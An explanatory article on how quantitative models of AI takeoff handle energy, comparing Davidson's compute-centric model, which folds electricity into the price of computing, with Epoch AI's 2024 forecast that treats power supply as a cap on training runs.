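# How quantitative models of AI takeoff treat energy constraints

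## Takeoff models and the four ways energy can enter them

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capabilities or economic output would grow once AI begins to automate research and other work. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Economists took up the question much later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces their field to a 2017 paper on AI and growth by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and counts Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) among the early formal models of takeoff.

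In all these models, takeoff depends on computing, which runs on electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Some takeoff models still have no term for energy. Others include energy in different ways, which can lead to very different forecasts.

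### The feedback loop

A takeoff model starts from present-day quantities, such as the stock of computing and the money and labour going into research. It combines these with assumptions about how much progress a given research effort yields and how much computing it takes to train AI that can do a given share of human tasks. The model then projects computing, software and often GDP over time, along with the length of the takeoff, which is the number of years between AI that can do some of the work people do and AI that can do nearly all of it.

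The calculation centers on a feedback loop. Better AI automates more tasks, which raises output and attracts investment. That investment pays for more computing, which developers use to train better AI. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, show a parallel loop through hardware research, in which better AI speeds up chip design and makes computing cheaper. There is also a software loop, in which AI can improve the algorithms used to train later AI.

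Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of such a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1%. In their simpler models, where everything feeds back into software, growth accelerates without any outside push if the strengths of the loops add up to more than one, and dies out if they add up to less. Because the elasticities are multiplied, one link close to zero makes its whole loop weak, even if the other links are strong. Energy matters mainly at the link between money and computing.

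In this field, "compute" means computing resources, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines as specialised chips plus the data centres and electricity that run them. Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a chip. The size of a training run is given in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Numbers this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Growth of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year means doubling annually.

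A count of physical FLOP leaves out improvements in software, so takeoff models usually work with effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

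### From power to FLOP

Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts, or joules per second. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in joules or kilowatt-hours. An average American household uses about 10,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year, which is an average power of a little under 1,200 watts. The United States had about 1,200 GW of generating capacity in 2023 but produced 477 GW on average, because demand fluctuates and solar and wind output varies. A limit on computing could therefore be a limit on peak capacity or on energy over the year, and the two can differ by more than a factor of two.

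A short identity links electricity to computation:

FLOP = power × time × FLOP per joule × utilisation

FLOP per joule is the energy efficiency of computing. Utilisation is the fraction of its rated speed at which a chip does useful work.

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, serves as a worked example. It performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers and draws up to 700 watts. In its 2024 forecast of AI scaling, Epoch AI estimated the full demand at 1,700 watts per chip. The other equipment in the cluster nearly doubles the chip's own draw, and cooling and power distribution add roughly a fifth to that total. Epoch AI found in 2025 that processors account for about 40% of the power in AI data centres, which would imply a similar 1,750 watts. Dividing 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by 1,700 watts gives about 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule.

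One gigawatt running for a year is 3.15 × 10¹⁶ joules. That is enough to run about 590,000 H100s for the year, which would perform about 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP at full utilisation. Real training runs fall well short of full utilisation. At 40%, a common assumption, the chips would perform 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 700 times the computation used to train GPT-4.

The identity is consistent with a real case. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on 16,000 H100s, a cluster of about 27 megawatts. Meta used 16-bit numbers, which halve the chip's speed, so full utilisation would have produced about 10²⁶ FLOP. The run used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilisation just under 40%.

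(Efficiency figures need some care. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) credits the H100 with up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second per watt, which looks close to the number above. But it is for 16-bit arithmetic and the chip alone. Overhead cuts it by a factor of about 2.4 and 8-bit arithmetic doubles it, so the near-match is a coincidence.)

The four factors multiply, so their growth rates in orders of magnitude add. Energy efficiency has improved by about 40% a year, or 0.15 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Efficiency gains at the historical rate cover about a fifth of that growth. The rest has to come from more power, longer runs, lower precision or fuller use of the chips. Of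 these, only power can keep growing by large factors for long.

### Four treatments of energy

Suppose a developer has $30 billion to spend on H100s at $30,000 each, the price in Epoch AI's forecast. The amount of computing the developer gets depends on how a takeoff model treats energy.

**Energy absent.** If C is the amount of computing, B the budget and p the price of the chips for one unit of computing, then

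C = B / p

Under the formula, the developer gets a million chips whether or not the 1.7 GW needed to run them is available. Some modellers also leave out the budget and assume a growth rate, as in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), where installed computing doubles every six months.

**Energy as a cost.** Here each unit of computing carries an extra charge e for the electricity to run it:

C = B / (p + e)

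Epoch AI estimated the cost of energy assuming that developers would have to pay for new gas power plants themselves. For each H100, construction would cost $1,500 to $4,000, and electricity for a 270-day training run would cost about $2,000. At the top of that range, energy adds 20% to the cost of the chip, so a budget that would otherwise buy a million chips buys about 830,000. If computing grows fivefold a year, it makes up this shortfall in about six weeks.

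The energy charge grows relative to the cost of chips. Computing per dollar had been doubling every two years and computing per watt only every three, so each dollar of chips needs more and more power, and Epoch AI expected energy to reach 40% of chip costs by 2030. Even at 40%, the delay is about two and a half months. More important for a takeoff, the elasticity of computing with respect to the budget is still one, so twice the money buys twice the chips and the investment loop runs at full strength. Davidson's compute-centric model includes energy this way, as part of the price of computing. The weak point is the assumption that e does not depend on how much electricity developers want. Epoch AI attached that condition to its estimate, and thought that going far beyond about 100 GW would take unprecedented effort.

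**Energy as a cap.** A power cap is an upper limit on the electricity available for computing that no amount of spending in the model can raise. If P is the cap and k the computing that one watt supports, then

C = the smaller of B / (p + e) and k × P

With a cap of 1 GW, the developer can run about 590,000 chips, even if it doubles its budget to 60 billion dollars. Once the cap binds, the elasticity of computing with respect to spending drops from one to zero, so the loop through investment stops. The loops through research continue under the cap, because better chips raise k and better software raises the value of each FLOP. But if power, run length, precision and utilisation all stay fixed, physical computing grows only as fast as energy efficiency, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, down from five.

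The height of the cap matters as much as its existence. A cap near a power grid's present supply can bind within a few years, but the planetary ceiling on computation in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, is many orders of magnitude further away.

**Energy as a produced input.** In this treatment people can build more energy supply, but building it takes energy. The energy payback time, τ, is the time an energy system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a system with output E devotes all of that output to its own expansion, it adds E/τ of new output per unit of time, so its growth rate g has a limit:

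g ≤ 1 / τ

Binder's input-output model, from the series of posts *The AI industrial explosion*, treats energy as something the economy must build before it can grow. This requirement contributes to a broader limit, the maximum growth rate, which is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

If the payback time is one year and the developer starts with 1 GW, supply takes at least about eight months to double, and at least a little over six to reach the 1.7 GW that a million chips need. Any electricity that goes to chips in the meantime lengthens the wait. Unlike under a cap, the developer does eventually get the million chips. Extra spending adds almost no computing at first, but adds more as supply catches up. Economists often represent such delays less strictly with an adjustment cost, an extra cost that rises the faster a stock of capital is expanded. A developer facing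 one can always get the power sooner by paying more.

### Substitution and time

The effect of an energy shortage also depends on how easily other inputs to production can replace energy, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is zero, inputs must be used in fixed proportions, so another H100 with no electricity adds nothing. If it is between zero and one, adding more of the plentiful input raises output only towards a ceiling set by the scarce input. If it is one or higher, enough of the plentiful input can always make up for the shortage.

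Cunningham and colleagues give an example with an elasticity of one half. Two algorithms are both necessary, and total compute is the sum of what each uses, so overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two algorithms. If both start at 1, A is 0.5. Making the first algorithm ten times as efficient raises A to 0.91, and making it infinitely efficient raises A only to 1. The same arithmetic would apply to an economy with unlimited AI labour and a fixed supply of energy if the elasticity between them were also one half.

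A developer short of power has some substitutes. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the computing per watt, though developers can't repeat that step many times. A longer training run spreads the same computation over more months, but Epoch AI doubted that runs would exceed a year, since developers want to start afresh with better methods. Software is the most promising substitute. Models built on effective compute treat it as a perfect one, so doubling software efficiency exactly offsets halving the hardware. Cunningham and colleagues think this is wrong for algorithmic progress so far, because the gains have been larger at large scales of computing. If better algorithms need more hardware to produce their gains, a power cap could slow the software loop too.

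Which treatment is reasonable also depends largely on how long takeoff lasts. Epoch AI estimated that developers could expand the power supply with gas or solar within three to five years of deciding to. Parts of the grid move more slowly: new transmission lines in the United States typically took about ten years, and new power plants waited an average of five years for a connection. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that at full speed it would take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Over 18 months, the power available is roughly what exists or is already under construction, so it is fair to model energy as a cap. If takeoff lasts ten years, most of the power it uses could come from plants that nobody has yet ordered,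 and how fast they can be built matters more than the initial supply.

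## Davidson's compute-centric model: energy inside the price of computing

Davidson published his model in June 2023, while working for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. The model estimates how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. It weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means employers could profitably adapt their workflows to the AI within a year.

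The model extends Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when developers would have enough compute to train human-level AI. Davidson added a weaker AI as a starting point, so the length of takeoff depends on how much more effective compute the stronger AI needs and how fast the largest training run grows. Epoch AI coded the complete version, the Full Takeoff Model, and built a website where anyone can enter their own parameters.

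### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson calls this distance the effective FLOP gap. His best guess was 4 orders of magnitude, but he thought anything from 1 to 8 was plausible. In his central scenario, with 2020 algorithms, training AI that can do 20% of tasks would take 10³² FLOP, and training AI that can do all of them would take 10³⁶. According to his full *Takeoff speeds report*, the largest public training run as of July 2022 had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

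Davidson acknowledged that the evidence for the size of the gap is weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 5 orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability, in people and in animals, suggested a gap of about 2. He also thought it hard to automate only part of a job, which points to a smaller gap because AI might do little work in practice until it could do nearly all of the job.

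In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer objects to Davidson averaging these estimates. The reviewer argues that several are lower bounds, so the largest should count most, and that averaging makes the gap too small. If the reviewer is right, takeoff would be slower than the model predicts.

### How fast the largest training run grows

The central equation of the model is:

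effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Davidson split the dollars further, into worldwide spending on computing and the share of the world's computing that goes to the largest training run. He then guessed how fast each would grow after "wake up", when governments and companies grasp how much AI could be worth. The model assumes this happens once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks.

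| Component | Continuous growth rate after "wake up" | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world computing in the largest run | 75%, up to a ceiling | 0.33 |
| Worldwide spending on computing | 22% | 0.10 |
| FLOP per dollar | about 25% at first | 0.11 |
| Software | 31% | 0.13 |

(Davidson's documents disagree about the growth of the share. The figures range from about a doubling to a tripling each year.)

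The rates add up to about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. That pace can't last, because one training run can use only a limited share of the world's computing. Davidson put the realistic maximum at about 10%, for example 30% of all computing for four months. Once the share stops rising, growth falls to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Growth averages about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year over a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, so takeoff lasts about eight years. A gap of 2 would take only two or three years, since moving existing chips into one large run would cover half of it.

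### Research and automation

The eight-year figure ignores everything AI could do to speed up its own development. To include it, Davidson used semi-endogenous growth equations, a standard tool in economics in which research drives progress but new ideas become harder to find. If R is all the research done so far, A is the quality of the technology and k is a constant, then

A = k × Rʳ

Each doubling of R doubles A r times. Davidson estimated r for hardware by dividing the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative research spending. Between 1970 and 2008 the rates were 61% and 8.5%, so r was about 7. Between 2008 and 2018 r was 4.3. He settled on 5.2 for hardware, from data on graphics chips, and 1.25 for software, where the data were much poorer. The model also discounts a year's research when many people work at once, because they duplicate each other's efforts.

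In these equations, more money alone speeds up hardware progress only slowly. If annual research spending suddenly began to grow by 17% a year instead of 5%, cumulative spending would take about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year. AI can shorten this delay by doing some of the research.

If AI takes over a fraction x of all tasks and people move to the remaining ones, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x), because each remaining task gets more workers. Davidson's best guess for the elasticity of substitution between tasks is two thirds, which means that the tasks AI can't do limit total output. Under that guess, output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − x)³ if AI could do unlimited amounts of its own tasks. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight. Davidson applied the same formula to software research, hardware research and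 GDP.

Some tasks also need machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson guessed that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would raise GDP only about sixfold but would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the scarce equipment is the computing power needed for experiments.

At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest run, converts that into a share of tasks AI can do, and updates software, hardware and GDP accordingly.

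### Results

With human investment alone, the full model gives a takeoff of about 12 years, longer than the simple calculation because it includes more bottlenecks. Automation shortens this to about 5 years. Davidson then ran a Monte Carlo analysis, repeating the simulation 10,000 times with parameters drawn at random from the ranges he thought plausible. The median takeoff was 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

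The median fell below 5 years partly because Davidson redrew any set of parameters implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. This ruled out many of the large gaps and lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. He also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, he kept a median of 3 years but widened the range, with a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20.

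The model's results depend most on how much computation it takes to train AI that can do everything. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff time fell to 1.7 years.

### Where the electricity is

The model's central equation is in dollars rather than watts. Davidson has said that he modelled the costs of energy, semiconductors and silicon only to the extent that they are implicit in the trend in FLOP per dollar. This amounts to assuming that developers can always buy the power for another chip at a roughly constant price and without waiting.

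Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* estimates what AI labour would cost from the price of renting chips. An A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020, rented for $1 an hour. Ten of them would match a common estimate of the human brain's computing speed, so the equivalent of a brain would cost $10 an hour. That $10 already includes energy, because the owner of a rented chip normally pays for its electricity.

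Energy is a small part of that price. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, or about a kilowatt with overheads like those of an H100 cluster. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up about a tenth of the rent. If electricity prices tripled, the equivalent of a brain would cost $12 an hour instead of $10. A model can therefore reasonably ignore changes in electricity prices, as long as developers can get the electricity. Rental prices don't show whether they can, because they cover only chips that already have power.

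The historical trend in FLOP per dollar is even less informative about energy. Davidson's main data series converts chip speed per dollar into total FLOP per dollar with a constant factor, based on an assumed chip life of two years. A constant factor can't reflect a rise in electricity's share of the cost, which Epoch AI later expected.

Davidson considered a shortage of chips rather than energy. If AI added trillions of dollars to the economy, he wrote, demand could push chip prices back up, and "the supply of computer chips will be the key bottleneck" on how many AIs people could run. He expected chip design and manufacturing to limit the world's computing after "wake up" more than willingness to pay would.

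Davidson based his 22% growth rate on a comparison of three figures: the recent revenue growth of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips (14–29% a year); the growth of munitions production in wartime (20–45%); and the growth implied by the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory (14–35%, if the number of factories doubles in that time). He would have been surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%. The comparison does not include power stations or grid connections. The model does include a delay between hardware research and the production of better chips, partly because manufacturers may need new factories.

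In the same report, Davidson mentions physical limits on hardware when discussing research. As FLOP per dollar approaches those limits, r falls towards zero. This restricts how cheap computing can become, but not how much electricity all the world's chips can draw.

Spending has a ceiling too, of 10% of world output a year, or about $10 trillion. At the price and power draw of an H100, that would buy about 330 million chips, which would need some 570 GW. The United States generates less than that on average. (Davidson's simulations usually reach full automation before spending gets that high.)

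To add energy, one would need a further quantity. Davidson treats worldwide spending on FLOP as roughly the number of chips, and FLOP per dollar as the computing done by each chip. The power they need is then

power = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip ÷ FLOP per joule

The central equation covers the number of chips and their speed but has no term for energy efficiency. If efficiency improves at its historical rate of 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, Davidson's initial growth rates imply that total power demand rises by only about 0.06 orders of magnitude, or 15%, a year. Moving chips into the largest training run doesn't increase total demand, though the site of the run must have enough power. Leaving energy out probably does little harm at this stage.

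Folding energy into the price of computing matters more near the end of takeoff. In the last year before full automation, the median doubling time of FLOP per dollar in Davidson's simulations is 0.3 years, equivalent to a tenfold increase in a year. How much power this requires depends on how the chips improve. If a new chip has the same speed and power draw as the old one but costs half as much, FLOP per dollar doubles, and a developer who spends the same amount needs twice the electricity. If the new chip instead has the same speed and price but draws half the power, FLOP per dollar barely changes. Davidson's equation would treat this as almost no progress, although a developer short of electricity could now run twice as many chips.

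Better software may not fully make up for missing power, for the reason Cunningham and colleagues give. The unnamed reviewer estimated the size of this effect by comparing transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, with the older LSTM networks. The reviewer found that the advantage of transformers grew with computation, and that going from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would increase it by a further factor of about 150.

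### Kannegieter's review

Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) raises a different problem of physical supply. Kannegieter accepted the feedback loop at the centre of the model but gave five separate reasons to expect later dates. He thought that training data would get worse, that current models couldn't reason abstractly, that automation would raise GDP by less than Davidson assumed, and that researchers would duplicate more of each other's work. (Later models have overtaken some of his evidence on reasoning, such as a best score of 31% on the ARC puzzles.)

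Kannegieter's fifth reason was that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could destroy the capacity of TSMC, which made about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. He estimated that hardware progress would then stop for about 20 months, until competitors caught up. He cited a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of a 30% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2030. Multiplying that probability by the 20 months gives an expected delay of about six months. One commenter replied that new American factories would make the problem less serious after about five years.

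Davidson replied to the other four arguments. He agreed that his GDP assumptions were "aggressive and unrealistic" but doubted that this changed the results much, since the fraction of GDP that people invest in AI matters more than GDP itself. He did not address the argument about Taiwan. He may have accepted it, since he had said he would focus on points of disagreement.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the wider lessons of his research, Davidson listed the difficulty of expanding chip production as one reason takeoff might be slow.

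An invasion would break the model's link between money and computing, as a power shortage could. But the delay Kannegieter describes ends when other manufacturers catch up, and lengthens takeoff only if it happens during takeoff. A power shortage could last as long as demand for electricity grows faster than supply, slowing the growth of computing throughout.

### How the parameters have aged

Davidson's growth rates are now mainly of historical interest. He assumed a doubling in software every 2.5 years before "wake up" and called this conservative. His own post cites estimated doubling times of 10 and 16 months for image-recognition algorithms. The 700-fold improvement that Cunningham and colleagues report between 2019 and 2026 equals a doubling about every nine months, or 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

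The physical computation in the largest runs has also grown faster than Davidson expected. His rates imply growth of about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.2 once their share of the world's computing stops rising, while Epoch AI puts the actual growth since 2020 at 0.7. Adding 0.4 for software gives about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, developers would cross a gap of 4 orders of magnitude in less than four years without help from automation, half as long as in his simple calculation. This comparison is rough because the software estimate comes from matching GPT-2, a small, old model, and progress on the largest models may differ.

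Faster growth makes the assumption about power harder to defend. If electricity supplied all the growth in physical computation that efficiency gains don't cover, the power used by the largest training run would grow about 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, it would rise a hundredfold in under four years, about as long as Epoch AI thought developers would need to expand the power supply with gas or solar.

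## Epoch AI's 2024 forecast: power supply as a cap on training runs

Davidson's model works in dollars and leaves out electrical power. Epoch AI's August 2024 forecast, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, instead starts from physical supplies, such as power stations and chip factories, and calculates the largest training run they could support. Developers had been increasing the computation in their largest runs about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would lead to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which was itself about 10,000 times the size of GPT-2's.

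The forecast considers four things that could end this trend early: shortages of electric power, chips, and training data, and the time that data takes to pass through a very large model. For each, Epoch AI estimated what would be available in 2030 and converted it into FLOP. The lowest of the four results is the largest feasible run, so power supply is one cap on the size of a training run.

The power analysis covers only the United States. Epoch AI noted that developers might prefer to build elsewhere, since China had installed more than 1,000 GW of generating capacity in a decade and the United Arab Emirates approves power projects readily. A US power shortage could therefore move training runs abroad without making them smaller.

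### Demand: about 6 GW

Epoch AI's forecast starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 MW. The compute used in frontier training runs was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. Six years of growth at that rate would bring the 2030 run to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as Llama's. With the same chips and the same training time, it would need 135 GW. Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce this power requirement.

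Chips would do more computing per joule. Between 2010 and 2024 the energy efficiency of the chips used for AI training improved by a factor of 1.28 a year, which compounds to about 4 over six years. Developers would also move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles the computing per watt. (Researchers had demonstrated training with 4-bit numbers too, but Epoch AI left this out because it might not prove practical.) Finally, runs would last longer. Their length had been growing by 20% a year, enough to triple it by 2030, from Llama's 72 days to about 216. Together these changes give

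power = 27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

which Epoch AI rounds to 6 GW. As a check, 5.6 GW running for 216 days, at 40% utilisation and four times the H100's FLOP per joule, does come to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Spreading a training run over more time reduces the power it needs, but not the total energy. The 2030 run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's but use about 625 times as much energy, or about 29 terawatt-hours. That is only 0.7% of the electricity the United States generated in 2023. The difficulty is delivering 6 gigawatts to one developer for seven months. Few industrial sites draw close to that much power. A large aluminium smelter in Australia draws 850 megawatts, and the Large Hadron Collider peaks at 200 megawatts.

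Small changes in the assumptions considerably change the 6 GW estimate. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, as it has for the leading AI chips, the run would need only about 3 GW. If runs stayed at 72 days, it would need 17 GW. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now reports for frontier language models, it would need about 18 GW. The assumption about run length looks the most doubtful. In 2025, Epoch AI expected growth in run length to slow and estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) instead based its estimate of 9 GW on the power needs of the largest AI clusters, which had been doubling every year.

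### Supply at a single campus

A developer can power a campus from a neighbouring power station or from the local grid. Amazon had contracted for up to 960 MW from a 2.5 GW nuclear plant beside its data centres in Pennsylvania, more than 35 times the power of Llama's cluster. Two utilities objected that Amazon would avoid its share of the grid's costs, and wanted to limit it to 300 MW. At least 27 American power stations are larger than the Pennsylvania plant, but long-term contracts already commit much of their output. New plants this large are rare. Epoch AI could find only two above 3 GW built since 2000, and one of them, in Florida, took five years from permit to completion.

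The forecast bases its estimate for a local grid on Northern Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the country, nearly 300, with a combined peak capacity of 5 GW. Dominion, the region's main utility, expected data-centre demand to quadruple in fifteen years, or grow about 10% a year. At that rate, and with similar plans from other utilities, the region might have around 10 GW by 2030, all of which would be needed for a 10 GW training run.

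Industry plans were smaller. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest American utility company, thought sites for 1 GW data centres existed but a 5 GW site would be hard to find. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing a campus called Stargate that might need 5 GW by 2030. Epoch AI settled on 1 to 5 GW, enough for training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

One campus could host the training run that the trend predicts only near the top of this range. At 5 GW, the run would take more than 300 days. In 100 days, about the length of GPT-4's training, the same campus would produce about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a third of what the trend predicts.

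### Supply across many sites

Developers can overcome the limits of one site by splitting a training run across several. During training, a model processes data in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one. Several data centres can each process part of a batch, then exchange their results before the next batch begins. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre.

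Epoch AI checked whether the time taken by these exchanges would slow training too much. If a fibre loop of 11,000 km connected all the main data-centre regions of the United States, each exchange would take at least 110 milliseconds because of the speed of light in fibre. A 300-day run would still have time for about 240 million exchanges. With batches of 60 million tokens (fragments of text, typically shorter than a word), that would be enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so distance isn't a serious obstacle.

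Bandwidth is a tighter limit. Sites connected through a single high-end 2024 network switch, which carries 51 terabits per second, would need about five seconds to exchange the results for a model with 16 trillion parameters, limiting a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But developers can install many switches in parallel, and switches improve every year. Epoch AI expected links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second by 2030, which would allow runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Laying more fibre costs little compared with the chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* later analysed a 10 GW run over 23 sites and found that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

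That leaves the question of how much power one company could gather across all its sites. No one publishes this figure, so Epoch AI worked it out in steps:

1. American data centres consumed a little over 20 GW on average. They typically use 40–60% of the capacity they have installed, which implies a total capacity of about 40 GW.
2. If capacity grows by 15% a year, it reaches about 90 GW in 2030.
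3. Data centres that do other work, such as cloud storage and web services, had about 37 GW of the total. At 8% growth a year they need about 60 GW in 2030.
4. The remaining 30 GW is available for AI, ten times what AI data centres had at the end of 2023.
5. The best-supplied company has 33% of this and devotes 80% of its share to one training run. That is 26% of 30 GW, or about 8 GW.

The 33% is based on chips because the data on chips are better than the data on power. At the start of 2024, Google probably had the largest stock of chips, between 400,000 and 1.4 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match the stock's speed) out of a total of 1.5 to 3.5 million.

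The 80% is more speculative. Epoch AI assumed that a company uses about as much compute to run a generation of models as it used to train them. If training compute quadruples each year, in 2030 a company needs one unit to run the models of 2029 and four units to train the next ones, so training takes 80% of the total. This counts all training as a single run and leaves nothing for experiments. A year later Epoch AI reported that training, experiments and running models each used about a third of AI power. A company that could use only a third of its power for its largest run would have about 3 GW for that run.

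### A small difference between two large numbers

The 30 GW for AI is what remains after subtracting one uncertain forecast from another. An error of 10% in the total capacity for 2030 is 9 GW, which changes the amount left for AI by 30%. Epoch AI thought that total growth of anywhere from 10% to 30% a year was achievable. It did not publish the results for individual growth rates, but its calculation is easy to repeat with 60 GW for other uses and the same 26% share:

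| Growth in total capacity per year | Total in 2030 | Left for AI | One training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 GW | 11 GW | 3 GW |
| 15% | 93 GW | 33 GW | 8 GW |
| 20% | 119 GW | 59 GW | 15 GW |
| 30% | 193 GW | 133 GW | 35 GW |

At 10% growth, a developer would have about half the power that the trend requires, and at 30% it would have six times the required amount. Tripling the growth rate therefore increases the power available for a single run about twelvefold, even though total power less than triples.

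The power available for AI also depends on demand from other data centres, with growth forecasts ranging from 8% to 11% a year. At 11%, other uses would take 69 GW, and the central estimate of the power available for one run would fall from 8 GW to 6 GW, no more than the run needs. If total capacity grew by only 10%, almost nothing would be left for AI. The full model avoids this result by capping the growth rate of other uses at that of total capacity, so AI keeps at least its present share.

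The subtraction also leaves AI only the power that other customers don't use. But Epoch AI pointed out that cloud companies could move capacity from other services to AI if AI earned more. Outbidding factories and households for power would be harder, because state commissions scrutinise how American utilities set their prices.

To account for all these uncertainties at once, Epoch AI ran a simulation that drew each input from a range of plausible values. The largest distributed run in 2030 could have anywhere from 2 to 45 GW, which corresponds to 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. These are 80% confidence intervals, as are all the ranges in the forecast. The FLOP range is wider than the power range because chip efficiency and the length of the run also vary. In simplified form, the simulation finds the largest run that power allows as

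the larger of (one campus) and (the smaller of distributed power and bandwidth)

so a developer chooses between one big site and a network, and a network needs both electricity and fast connections.

The simulation correlates some of its inputs, and one of the correlations appears to have the wrong sign. Epoch AI reasoned that developers short of power would train for longer, so slow growth in power should go with long runs. But the published correlation between power growth and run length is +0.5, which pairs slow growth with short runs. If the code uses the same sign, the FLOP range is too wide at both ends.

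### Power compared with chips, data and latency

The forecast sets the power estimates beside those for the other three constraints:

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
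| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Chip manufacturing was limited by advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and by production of the fast memory itself. Silicon wafers were plentiful, since the H100s Nvidia planned to ship in 2024 needed only about 5% of the output of the relevant TSMC production lines. Epoch AI expected production of AI chips to grow by 30–100% a year. In its median case, one developer could train on 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

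The range for data is the widest, partly for a mathematical reason. A common rule for using computation efficiently, known as Chinchilla scaling, calls for 20 tokens of data per model parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so if D is the number of tokens, a run needs

6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

The FLOP estimate scales with the square of the number of tokens, so a 50-fold range in tokens becomes a 2,500-fold range in FLOP. The estimate includes images and video but excludes data generated by AI models, which might remove the limit but require a lot of computing.

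Latency is the last of the four constraints to limit training runs as they grow. A model has to finish one batch before it starts the next, and each batch must pass through the model's layers in order. Larger models have more layers and need more data, so past a certain size the run can't finish in time, however many chips the developer adds.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, and that power would probably be the first constraint to limit larger runs, followed by chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise considers energy unlikely to stop the growth of training compute before the end of the decade.

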